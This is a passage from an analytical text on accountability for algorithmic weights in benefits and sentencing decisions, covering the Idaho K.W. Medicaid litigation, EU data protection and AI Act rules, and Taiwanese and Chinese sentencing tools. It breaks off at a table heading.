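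The Department appealed and lost in June 2015. It had argued that calculating a lower budget takes nothing away, because the service plan comes later and the participant can appeal. The Ninth Circuit answered that the budget capped what a participant could receive, so a lower budget already removed something the person was entitled to. The court also thought it illogical to deny people an explanation on the ground that they could have a hearing, since they needed the explanation to prepare for the hearing. Constitutional due process requires an agency to give its reasons in enough detail for the person to respond. Because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, the court strictly held only that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

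### What the judge found in the data

The case then turned from the notices to the weights. In March 2016, the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how the Department had built the formula from 2009 and 2010 records.

| Stage | Records left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| All participant records | 3,512 | 100% |
| After removing plainly erroneous ones | about 2,212 | 63% |
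| After removing unmatched Medicaid numbers | about 1,569 | 45% |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 | 28% |
| Used to calculate the weights | 733 | 21% |

One of the discarded records showed a budget of $24 million. The software could not use 265 of the records that the analysts loaded, and at the time nobody asked why. A later analysis found that crucial assessment data were missing. (The judge put the unused share at 66 per cent, which seems to count from the 2,212 records and not from the original 3,512.)

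The Department replied that its final sample was statistically significant, but the main difficulty was that the sample appeared to be unrepresentative. A regression can produce usable weights from 733 people if they resemble the rest. Here, the Department's own analyst had noticed that one region of the state was substantially underrepresented because of a change in its record-keeping. The judge added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

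Department staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or 360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600. The Department pointed out that participants on average spent less than their budgets allowed, but that did not help those whose budgets were too small, and the Department had never checked how many there were. It also knew that it should recalculate the weights every year and had not done so. One manager testified that lawyers had advised the Department to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit. That advice may have been prudent for a defendant, but it delayed repairs to the formula.

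The Department used to offer a human review called reconsideration, which raised 62 per cent of the budgets reviewed. The people who asked for it were presumably those who thought their budgets too low, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate across all budgets. When the Department abolished the review, participants were left with a formal appeal that was much harder to use.

An appeal began with one of two managers, who could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety". No regulation defined the phrase, and participants who were refused did not learn why. At the next stage, a hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not change the budget. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and the Department did not pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. One service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an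 appeal without help.

Even a participant with a good lawyer could not show the hearing officer the main evidence. Part of the budget depended on a booklet of about 20 pages, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, in which the assessor scored tasks such as copying a circle. Assessors transferred the scores to worksheets by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The Department refused to allow the booklet at hearings because its publisher held the copyright.

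Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. The court ordered the Department to produce four plans: to let participants use the booklet in appeals, to find each of them a committed representative, to define "health and safety", and to improve the formula and test it regularly. The two sides also agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the Department's budget-setting methods.

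Idaho's Department had more of the four parts of accountability than most agencies do. It had built the formula, it could change the weights, and state law made it responsible for the budgets. But no one outside the Department could make it explain them. The consequences also came late, and only because a court imposed them. By March 2016 they included $400,234.26 in the plaintiffs' legal fees.

The notices were hard to write, and the court rejected three drafts in four years. The third had boxes for an assessor to tick if the participant's answers had changed, or if the assessor had observed or "verified" a change. Judge Winmill objected that an assessor could tick "verified" without saying how. The draft also had no box for a change in the formula, which was what had happened in 2011, so that would have come under "Other". The Department had gone through several versions of the tool before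 2011. A list of documents in the case's *Preliminary Injunction* includes versions 4 and 5, dated four days apart in July 2009. A useful notice would have to show whether the person's answers, the weights, or both had changed.

### A manual that the publisher would not share

The parties settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The Department promised a new way of setting budgets, which both sides hoped to have within two years. It chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A). An assessor and the participant discuss 49 items and rate the type, frequency and amount of support that each requires on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings lead to a support level, and a table of typical services for that level leads to a budget. This table, which people had drawn up, was to replace the Department's statistical formula.

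The argument about secrecy continued over the SIS-A manual, which tells assessors what to consider when they rate an item such as "interacting with community members". Its publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to let participants have it under any circumstances. The plaintiffs asked only that people whose budgets had fallen be able to request it for an appeal, after signing a copyright form.

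In August 2023, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused the Department's request to keep the manual from participants. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), without the manual the assessment would remain a "black box", and nobody could prove that an assessor had applied it wrongly. Dale did not order the Department to publish the manual, but she said that participants may need all or part of it once they have a right to appeal, and she suggested independent trained assessors as an alternative. She doubted that the Department's offer of a second assessment by somebody else would solve the problem. A second assessor's rating would not show the participant what was wrong with the first.

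The ruling doesn't bind other states, but it matters outside Idaho because 20 of them and the District of Columbia were using the same scale, according to the ACLU of Idaho. The court confirmed the ruling in March 2024, and the publisher would no longer work with Idaho.

By then the Department had missed a court deadline of June 2022 for the new system. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found it in civil contempt. Judge Winmill blamed the Department for deciding on its own to postpone the launch when federal pandemic funding would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It could have asked for more time. The choice of the SIS-A was not the reason for the finding. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had compared three tools, and apparently none of its members had thought to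 ask about the manual. As a penalty, the Department had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for monitoring the case for a year. The judge, who had spent 13 years on the case, wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

### Where the Idaho case stands

The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 paper in which the Department told legislators that it was "back to square one". A special master, Ruby Moore, now helps the two sides choose a tool and reports to the judge. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities described a plan for adults with disabilities and parents to rate three candidate tools, which would give the people affected some part in the choice. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare posted its final recommendation in February 2026, a report by the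 special master on 13 October, and information about a pilot of LON, apparently the new assessment, on 21 October.

Until a new system is ready, participants keep the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This is a substantial victory for them and has protected them from the 2011 weights for years, but it also means a budget may reflect what someone needed long ago.

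Some of the cost of the delay has fallen on people who had no say in the formula. In 2022 the legislature raised payments to companies that support people at home, partly to prepare for the new system. In 2026 it cut $21.8 million of that increase because the system had still not been introduced, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Legislators behind the cut say rates remain 33 per cent higher than four years earlier. One provider said she would have to let her programme director go.

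An agency buying an assessment today has less excuse than Idaho had. Before signing a contract, it can ask whether people who appeal may see the manual, and choose another supplier if they may not.

### What a person can demand in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right to ask directly for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

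The Court held that the agency must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

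If Ana's county were in the EU and its score decided her case automatically, the county could meet much of this duty in a sentence or two. Ana would be low risk without the missed court date. Ben would be low risk without the pending charge, or if he were 23 or older. These one-fact changes show people which entry is worth disputing, and researchers use the same changes to infer weights from outside.

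They do not show whether the weight is justified. Ana would learn that the missed date made the difference, but not why it counts for 3 or whether anyone has validated that number. The right also covers only automated decisions. If a person makes a real decision with the score as one consideration, an agency can argue that the right does not apply, so human review can weaken someone's claim to an explanation. However, under the Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling, a score can itself count as the decision when others rely on it heavily. The later ruling would also help a criminal defendant like Loomis less than someone refused a phone, because a separate directive applies when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to deal with offences, and its right of access does not mention the logic involved.

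### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. The strictest duties cover high-risk systems, which include many of those used to help decide claims for public benefits, assess the risk that someone will offend, or help judges apply the law to facts. Providers and deployers both have duties that correspond to the four parts of accountability.

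| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Manage risks, use suitable data and document the main design choices | Follow the instructions; public bodies must first assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Explaining | Give authorities the technical documentation and deployers usable instructions | Tell people that it uses the system, and explain its role in a decision if they ask |
| Changing | Correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules | Assign trained people with authority to oversee it, and suspend use if it presents a serious risk |
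| Consequences | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same maximum, but each country decides how far it fines public bodies |

The technical documentation must cover what the system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. That comes close to a duty to explain the weights, but the provider owes it to the authorities, not to the person scored. That person has a right against the deployer, which must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so it would help people whose cases an official actually reviews.

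Many of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties for uses such as benefits, policing and justice were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The 2030 deadline remains for systems that public bodies already use.

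A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A probation service that had its purchased weights refitted on its own records, as the Dutch inspectors recommended, might then also take on the provider's duties. That is fair, since the service would have chosen the new weights, but it also gives a cautious agency a reason not to update old ones.

### Does the duty to give reasons limit automation?

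Notices, explanations and documentation all tell people about a system after somebody has decided to use it. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that the duty to give reasons also limits what a court may hand over to a system in the first place. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries a summary, which can be set out in steps:

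1. A court can bind the parties only if there is a justification specific to the case, which a higher court can review and which a human judge wrote and can defend.
2. Statistical systems produce correlations, and these are not reasons specific to a case.
3. So a system may support a judge's decision but may not replace it.

De Oliveira treats giving reasons as part of what makes an act judicial, not merely as a way to make it transparent. On this view, the test of lawful use is whether the judge's own reasoning remains the legally operative act.

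The first step is too strong as a description of existing law. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and Virginia's judges do not have to give any for refusing an alternative sentence, yet both kinds of decision bind people. The step is more convincing as a view of what courts owe to somebody who stands to lose a lot. The Idaho rulings support that view for benefits, since participants could not contest their budgets without being given reasons.

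The step about correlations is partly right. The county can tell Ana that she got 3 points because she missed a court date, which is specific to her, but the fitted model contains no reason why a missed date should count that much against anyone. The federal criminal history table doesn't contain such a reason either, but the Sentencing Commission can be asked for one and has sometimes published it. A learned weight could have the same backing if a public body examined it, adopted it and explained why. De Oliveira's argument rules out only a weight that nobody is prepared to defend.

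Language models make the argument harder to apply because they can write readable, case-specific reasons that may not be what produced the result. The war-crimes experiment suggested that people do this too, so it is weak to insist on a human author on the ground that people know their own motives. A better ground is that a higher court can reverse a judge's decision and a disciplinary body can question the judge, while a model would suffer no consequences from either.

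De Oliveira's test may also be too easy to pass. The judge who sentenced Loomis gave reasons, and the score was one of them. If a judge starts from a score and then writes a page about the seriousness of the offence, the operative act is formally human-authored, even if the score decided the sentence.

Recent court rules are similar to De Oliveira's position. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted a resolution that allows AI as an aid under human supervision and leaves the judge responsible for the decision. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further in July 2025 and barred its district court judges from using AI tools to reach findings, orders or judgments.

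Such rules suit software that drafts or summarises, because a judge can read the draft, look up the cases and compare the summary with the file. They are much less useful for a risk score. A judge who accepts full responsibility for sentencing Loomis still cannot check a weight that the maker keeps secret. A hearing officer in Idaho who took the same responsibility could not have changed the amount the formula set.

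## When weights bind in practice without being enacted

Idaho's rules gave hearing officers no power to change a budget. The weights in most risk and sentencing tools are advisory, but officials may follow them so regularly that the weights govern people's cases much as a statute would.

A weight is *de facto law* if it is binding in practice but nobody with the power to make law has adopted it. *Binding in practice* means that officials follow the weight so regularly, or would find it so difficult to depart from, that it settles most cases even though it is formally optional. A speed limit also settles most cases, but it is ordinary law because a lawmaker enacted it. A points table that a county buys but its judges ignore is neither ordinary law nor de facto law.

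People who call a learned weight de facto law may have different things in mind:

| What they mean | Example from Ana's county | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials usually follow it | Judges order weekly reporting for nearly everyone with 3 points, and would not do so without the score | Decisions made with and without the score |
| It is costly to depart from | A judge who sends Ana home without conditions has to write reasons and may be criticised | The rules, the appeals, and what happens to judges who depart |
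| It shapes later weights | The county refits its table to decisions that the old table influenced | Records of what judges saw before they decided |

These can occur separately. Judges may follow a weight because they agree with it, even when departing from it would have no consequences for them. They may also depart from it often despite the consequences. A weight that shapes later weights need not bind anyone today, but it can cause a temporary habit to become a lasting standard.

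### Agreement and influence

Suppose that judges in two invented counties, Alder and Birch, order weekly reporting for 92 per cent of defendants with 3 points. When clerks hide the score, judges still order weekly reporting for 90 per cent of similar defendants in Alder, but for only 40 per cent in Birch. Judges agree with the score equally often in both counties, but it changes 2 decisions in 100 in Alder and 52 in 100 in Birch, so it settles most cases only in Birch.

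In the Taiwanese firearms study, the model agreed closely with the judges' decisions but could not have influenced them, because 連 and colleagues built it after the judges had decided. Some of the regularity in those decisions may still come from official sentencing tools that Taiwan's judges could already consult.

Recommendations from people raise the same problem. Kim and Chae (2017), in *Anchoring Effect of the Prosecutor's Demand on Sentence*, looked for a relationship between prosecutors' recommendations and judges' sentences in 2,773 Korean sexual crime cases. Anchoring could produce such a relationship, but so could the seriousness of the crime, since the prosecutor and the judge read the same file.

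The best comparison is random, as in the Wisconsin trial, which tested a whole tool by showing the judge the score in only some cases. To test a single weight, the county could cut the missed court date from 3 points to 2 in a randomly chosen half of its courtrooms and count how many defendants like Ana go home without conditions in each half. If the numbers are the same, the weight of 3 does not bind in practice, however often judges agree with it. The county should do this only if both weights are legally defensible, because some defendants will be scored under each. Where officials refuse to randomise, researchers can compare cases just before and after a launch, or just above and below a cut-off, as they did in Kentucky.

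### Is a weight like this really law?

Those who think so point to how officials and the people affected behave:

1. Officials treat the weight as the standard from which a decision starts.
2. People have to plan around it.
3. An official who departs from it has to defend the departure, while one who follows it does not.
4. For the people under it, a standard with these features does the work of an enacted rule.
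5. So the weight is law in practice.

A rule differs from a habit in that people are expected to defend departures from it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that when a group has a rule and not just a habit, members criticise those who break it and regard the criticism as justified. Ana's judges have a habit if they just happen to agree with the 3 points, but they have something closer to a rule if colleagues expect a judge who gives a missed date less weight to explain why.

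Planning around these weights is easy to observe. A federal prisoner may take a parenting course because PATTERN subtracts points for it, just as a driver may slow down because of a speed limit. Defence lawyers also have to know what a tool counts before they can advise a client on a plea.

Supporters of advisory tools reply that the score is one input among several. That describes many courts well, and the field studies of overrides found frequent departures. However, several inputs can record the same fact. Ana's file includes the missed court date that produced her 3 points, so a judge who reads both the file and the score may count it twice. The important measure is how often the result would change if the weight changed, which cannot be inferred from the number of inputs.

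They also reply that a judge may ignore the score. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the body that runs its courts, gave a similar answer about a program that drafts rulings, saying that judges keep the ultimate authority over the facts, the law and the sentence. Taipei Times (2023) reported that critics asked whether judges would still have the final say on the factors behind their judgments, and that they wanted lawyers and prosecutors to have access to the training database.

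The freedom to ignore a weight matters because judges can stop following an advisory weight without anyone repealing it, as Kentucky's judges gradually did with their bail tool. They cannot do that with a statute. But the reply fails where judges hardly ever use that freedom, since a defendant in Birch gains little from knowing that the judge could have disregarded the 3.

On Hart's theory, a rule belongs to a legal system if it passes the tests that officials accept for identifying law, such as enactment by a legislature. A software supplier's table of weights passes none of them, so calling the weights law without adding "de facto" would confuse law with something that resembles it. But if a weight affects people as a rule does, they have the same reasons to want notice of it, a chance to contest it and a public body that answers for it.

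### How a weight can shape its own replacement

Suppose judges would give an average of 12 months for an offence if they saw no recommendation. A model recommends 10 because its developers fitted it to older, lighter sentences. Judges who see the recommendation move 80 per cent of the way towards it, so the average sentence becomes 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4 months. The court then refits the model to those sentences, and the process repeats.

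| Round | Model's recommendation | Average sentence | Distance from the model | Distance from 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 10.40 | 10.72 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 10.72 | 10.98 | 0.26 | 1.02 |

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining error. After n rounds, the average sentence is 12 − 2 × 0.8ⁿ months, so it doesn't come within half a month of 12 until the seventh round. If the court refits the model every three years, that takes about twenty years. If judges follow the model completely, every sentence is 10 months, so every refitted model recommends 10 months and the error never shrinks.

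Keeping the old judgments in the data slows the correction further. If the court keeps the earlier judgments and adds an equal number from each round, the second recommendation is 10.2 instead of 10.4, and the average sentence in the third round is about 10.66 instead of 10.98.

The error is also hard to detect with the usual checks. In the first round, the sentences differ from the recommendation by 0.4 months on average, so the model looks very accurate, even though the judges' own view differs from the recommendation by 2 months. If judges always followed the recommendation, the model would appear perfect. New sentences are therefore poor evidence that the weights are right once a tool fitted to past sentences is in use.

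The calculation treats 10 months as an error only because it assumes that 12 is correct. If the judges were too harsh and the statute called for 10, the arithmetic would be the same, but the drift back to 12 would be the problem.

A court can break the cycle by hiding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases and fitting the next model to those cases alone. Sentences in those cases average 12 months, so the next model would recommend 12 months immediately. But otherwise similar defendants would get 12 months or 10.4 depending on a random draw. Asking every judge to record a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation avoids this, although judges who have used the tool for years may remember its figures.

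Taiwan's drafting program may have inherited some influence of this kind from official sentencing statistics. *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings* (Wu and Chung, 2023) reports that the program's developers trained it on rulings from 1996 to 2021. Judges had the statistics for some offences during the last ten of those years. If the statistics changed any sentences, the training data includes those changes.

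### How Taiwan built its sentencing systems

The Judicial Yuan started work on sentencing statistics in February 2011, after a public protest, the White Rose movement, criticized the courts for having no clear standards. It began with sexual offences. Young people doing civilian national service at the Judicial Yuan did much of the early coding, which involved reading judgments and recording their facts. The judge 王 (2022) describes how the tools work in *政府採購法第87條的量刑因子及操作基準* (*Sentencing Factors and Working Standards for Article 87 of the Government Procurement Act*).

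The *sentencing information system* is a searchable record of past sentences. Criminal judges, statisticians, computer specialists and coders went through each judgment and recorded the factors listed in Article 57 of the Criminal Code, such as motive, means, harm and attitude after the offence. A user ticks the factors present in a case and sees the range and distribution of past sentences in matching cases. The system does not need a fitted weight for each factor.

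The *sentencing trend system* uses learned weights. Statisticians fitted a regression to past judgments to estimate how strongly each factor affected the sentence. The Judicial Yuan then held focus groups in which judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, academics and civil groups discussed the factors and the size of their effects. The system covers eight groups of offences, including robbery, theft, drink-driving and telecom fraud, and produces a recommended sentence and a range.

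This review involved more of the people who use the results or are affected by them than the adoption of COMPAS or OxRec did. A defence lawyer in a focus group could object that past judges had given a factor too much weight, which no check of predictive accuracy would reveal. A published list of the weights the groups changed, with their reasons, would let others judge how much the groups achieved.

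In August 2018, the Judicial Yuan issued a sentencing guide that urges courts to consult these systems to avoid unreasonable disparity, as Conventus Law (2018) reported. A later team used machine learning to sort the factors in about 50,000 drink-driving judgments, according to PDIS's government account, *Answering "why only a light penalty?" for drink-driving*. Members of the public can enter facts such as breath alcohol and vehicle type to see the range of proposed penalties and similar cases.

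王 supports the tools and reminds the parties in court that they can use the figures in their arguments, but finds several faults. The information system covers too few years to reflect recent changes in sentencing, and ticking several factors often leaves no matching case. Users may define a factor differently. Some count any earlier conviction as a reason for a longer sentence, while others look at whether the earlier offence was similar. The tools may also conflict, and a judge has no rule for choosing between them.

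### When departing from the figures becomes a ground of appeal

Defendants have started to appeal when a sentence differs from the Taiwanese figures, even though the figures are officially for reference. 王 cites two High Court branches that responded differently.

In a 2022 case, the Taichung branch reviewed a sentence of 12 years and 6 months. The defence lawyer had submitted two searches, and each left out something in the defendant's favour.

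| Search | Counted | Left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Confession and surrender | Payment of the agreed compensation | Average of 12 years 10 months |
| Two | Confession and payment of compensation | Surrender | Recommended 12 years 5 months; range 11 years 5 months to 13 years 5 months |

The sentence was within the recommended range and only a month above the recommended figure, but the court overturned it as too heavy. It had considered the searches, the Article 57 factors and the family's statement that it no longer wanted to pursue the matter. Presumably the judges thought that a search with every mitigating factor would have produced a lower figure. A trial judge who reads this ruling has a reason to run the search before sentencing.

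In a 2018 case, the Tainan branch took the opposite view. It held that the figures are statistics about other cases, so they cannot bind a court's discretion or show that a sentence is wrong. A judge in Tainan can therefore ignore the recommendation more safely than one in Taichung, although both have the same software.

王 observes that these appeals make courts explain their sentences more fully. That is a benefit, since Taiwanese judgments used to give few reasons for the length of a sentence. But it can also make departing from the figures burdensome, even though no statute requires anyone to follow them. Taipei Times (2021) reported that a government panel had favoured a more formal system, in which a committee would have the power to make "relatively legally binding" sentencing rules.

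Scholars in Taiwan have warned against making sentencing systems compulsory. 蘇 (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Assist Sentencing in Courts?*, argues that compulsory use would make sentences more consistent but might intrude on the core of judging. Ho (2025), in *Judges and Algorithms*, adds that judges who rely heavily on a sentencing system may stop asking why they are punishing at all. Ho also finds algorithmic bias and a lack of transparency in Taiwan's current system. The worry about the purpose of punishment is more fundamental, because better data and more disclosure would not remove it.

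### What changed after the 2023 launch

On 6 February 2023, the Judicial Yuan launched two new sentencing information systems, called "evaluative" and "factual". *The Effect of the Number of Crimes* (Chao, 2026), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, tested whether the launch changed sentencing and found no significant effect.

Chao studied people sentenced for several offences at once. In Taiwan, the judge first sets a sentence for each offence and then a combined one, which must lie between the longest single sentence and the sum of them all. A thief with sentences of 3, 4 and 5 years can therefore get 5 to 12 years. Chao measured the length of the combined sentence and its ratio to the legal maximum, which is usually the sum.

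Chao looked for a sudden change by comparing cases on either side of 6 March 2023, a month after the launch, so that judges had time to start using the systems. The cases fell into four groups: theft punished by short detention, theft punished by imprisonment, drug use and drug selling. None of the eight estimates, one for length and one for the ratio in each group, was statistically significant. In three groups, sentence lengths were steadily becoming more alike over the whole period, but Chao found no consistent further change after the launch. For theft punished by imprisonment, the ratio seems to have varied slightly more after the launch.

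These results are too imprecise to rule out an important effect. The comparisons used between 19 and 103 cases on each side of the date. For drug selling, the estimate was a drop of 19 months with a standard error of 39, which is compatible with anything from a drop of about eight years to a rise of nearly five. For theft punished by imprisonment, where the average combined sentence was 8.6 months, the data are compatible with a change of up to about 3 months in either direction.

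The ratio could also miss the kind of influence the systems are most likely to have. If judges cut the sentence for each offence by a tenth after consulting them, and the combined sentence fell by a tenth as a result, the ratio would stay the same. Judges also had the older tools before 2023, so the launch may have changed little about what they could look up. The thesis is good evidence against a large and immediate change in how Taiwan's judges combine sentences for common offences, except perhaps for drug selling, but it does not show that the systems have no influence on the sentences for individual offences.

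Chao cites a 2020 study by 林常青 that did find that average drug sentences drifted slightly downwards and became less spread out after judges began to use an earlier system. A drift over several years can have many causes, though, and Chao found that combined sentences were falling throughout 2013 to 2023.

Chao also found that judges came closer to simply adding sentences together when there were fewer offences and the sentences were shorter. Combined sentences averaged 81 per cent of the maximum for theft punished by detention, but 41 per cent for drug selling. Chao suspects that judges anchor on the sum when it is small and abandon it when it looks too harsh. Chao warns that if a sentencing system only collects past judgments, its users may unknowingly continue this pattern.

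### Comparing Beijing's judges with one another

*量刑自由裁量权的边界* (*The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion*; 吴, 2021) proposes deliberately making judges' collective practice the standard. The study analysed 47,655 defendants whom Beijing's lower courts sent to prison between 2014 and 2020, to identify judges whose sentences differ markedly from their colleagues'.

吴 first measured how much of the variation in sentences depended on which of the 340 presiding judges heard the case. A regression then estimated the usual effect of each circumstance, such as a confession or the value of stolen goods, and how far each judge's sentences were from the average after adjusting for these circumstances. One proposed threshold flags a judge whose adjusted sentences are one standard deviation from the average, and a more tolerant one flags a judge at two.

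| Offence | Cases per judge | Variation due to the judge | Typical difference between judges | Flagged at one / two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 84.7 | 7.8% | 4.3 months | 24% / 7% |
| Fraud | 27.3 | 6.1% | 11.2 months | 26% / 6% |
| Intentional injury | 49.0 | 11.3% | 4.8 months | 28% / 9% |
| Robbery | 11.3 | 7.0% | 10.3 months | 22% / 8% |
| Traffic offences causing harm | 16.0 | 5.3% | 2.8 months | 23% / 7% |

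The typical difference is the standard deviation between judges, calculated from the variances that 吴 reports. It is easier to interpret than the share of variation. A share of variation is not a percentage of a sentence, so it does not support 吴's suggestion that a 10 per cent share could move a three-year sentence by about 4 months. The judge accounts for a smaller share of the variation for fraud than for injury, but the typical difference in months is more than twice as large for fraud.

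Some of the flagged judges may just have had unusual cases. Robbery sentences before the same judge vary by about 37 months, so an average over 11 cases would shift by about 11 months by chance. That is roughly as much as judges typically differ. Adjusting for the facts of each case reduces this noise but does not remove it.

吴 is most concerned about judges who stand out for several offences, and found 73 whom the stricter threshold flagged for at least two. The judges heard between three and four of the five offences on average, and the threshold flags about a quarter of judges for each, so roughly 65 to 80 judges would have two or more flags by chance. The 73 are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency. The seven judges who were unusually harsh for three or more offences are stronger evidence, because chance would produce only two or three.

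The proposal also has to justify treating most judges' practice as the standard for the rest. 吴 gives two reasons. The law requires similar sentences for similar cases in the same area and period, which a judge far from the average probably fails to provide. Chinese guidelines also ask judges to respond to social conditions, and the combined adjustments of many judges may reflect those conditions better than any one judge's. For example, repeat offending can raise a sentence by 10 to 40 per cent. If crime falls and most judges move towards 10 per cent, a judge who still adds 40 per cent is within the guidelines but far from what most judges do.

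These reasons support asking the unusual judge for an explanation, but they do not show that the majority is right. In the Taiwanese firearms study, most judges gave repeat offending almost no effect, so a judge who took the statute more seriously would have looked like the outlier.

The correction also has no natural end point, because the thresholds depend on the spread of judges' averages. Suppose those averages have a standard deviation of 4 months, so the tolerant threshold is 8 months. If warnings halve the spread, the threshold falls to 4 months, and a judge 5 months above the average gets flagged without having changed anything. A fixed limit in months would avoid this, but somebody would have to justify it.

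吴 proposes that the data and method be open to checking, and that judges know about the monitoring and be able to object. Under the proposal, supervisors should treat a flag as a reason to interview the judge, never as the only basis for a decision, and should keep in mind that colleagues or superiors may have influenced the sentence. With these safeguards, the scheme's main effect would be that judges spend more time on departures from the average and have to explain them. Otherwise, the average could become a rule that no lawmaker had enacted.

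### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have long experimented with using computers to calculate sentences. *刑事政策之量刑思辯*, by 劉 and 劉, describes a program that a court in Zichuan, Shandong province, introduced in 2004. Judges entered the circumstances of an offence, and the program returned a sentence. 劉 and 劉 object that it could not fit the punishment to the individual as well as a person could.

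Newer systems can compare a judge's sentence with those in similar cases and issue a warning if the difference is large. Courts in Jiangsu province have used such a platform. In a December 2022 document, the Supreme People's Court included deviation warnings among the uses of AI it wanted courts to develop. It also provided that AI results are only for reference, that judges make the decisions, and that judges may decline to use the tools.

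Other accounts describe less freedom for judges. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a South China Morning Post report that judges are supposed to consult an AI system before passing sentence and must explain in writing if they reject its advice. That report came out a few months before the Supreme People's Court's document, and practice probably differs between courts. Where judges must explain only their departures from the advice, rejecting it takes more work than accepting it, even if it is officially for reference.

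Deviation warnings could at least provide better evidence of their influence than most tools do. If a warning comes after the judge has drafted a sentence, the court has a record of what the judge would have done without it. The court could publish how many drafts changed after a warning, by how many months and in which direction. If nearly all the changed drafts moved to the average, the learned weights would be determining sentences that judges had wanted to set differently.

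### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

European data protection law has a test for scores that decision-makers are formally free to ignore. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors' weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

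The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

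The Court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation of the automated decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs a legal basis for automated decisions, such as a national law with suitable safeguards or the person's explicit consent.

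In courts, this standard would cover some advisory scores but not others. Virginia's judges refused most of the alternative sentences that their tool recommended, so they did not draw strongly on it. OxRec is harder to classify, because Dutch probation officers usually agreed with it but might have reached the same conclusions on their own. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court reasoned that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which in effect denied strong reliance, but nobody tested that.

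Agreement with the score in "almost all cases" is better evidence of reliance in a bank than in a courtroom. A lender processing a small loan may know little about the applicant beyond the score, so if low scores nearly always lead to refusal, the score is probably the reason. A judge has a file, two lawyers and often the defendant in person, and might reach the same result from those. For court tools, it would make more sense to apply the test to how much the score changes decisions. On that reading, Birch's judges draw strongly on the score and Alder's do not, although both groups agree with it in 92 per cent of cases.

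The figures should also be reported separately for each risk category. In *SCHUFA*, the effect of a low score mattered, whether or not a high score guaranteed a loan. A bail tool could likewise have little effect on most defendants but still determine whether those it rates high risk are detained. If judges detain 95 per cent of high-risk defendants when they see the score and 60 per cent of similar defendants when they do not, a modest average effect across all defendants would hide the group for whom the score comes closest to determining the decision.

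The ruling does not apply directly to bail or sentencing, even within the EU, but a court could extend its reasoning to the separate directive for criminal cases, which also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR generally does cover disability benefits and other civil claims. An agency that has an official sign off each computed budget could therefore be making automated decisions if the officials nearly always approve the figure because the formula produced it.

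## Who may enact weights, and by what procedure

A learned weight that binds in practice becomes ordinary law when a body with the power to make law adopts it, even if the number stays the same. Adoption makes that body accountable for the weight and usually gives people a chance to object before it affects them. American law offers four main routes to adoption.

| Route | Example | Who can object beforehand | How a weight changes |
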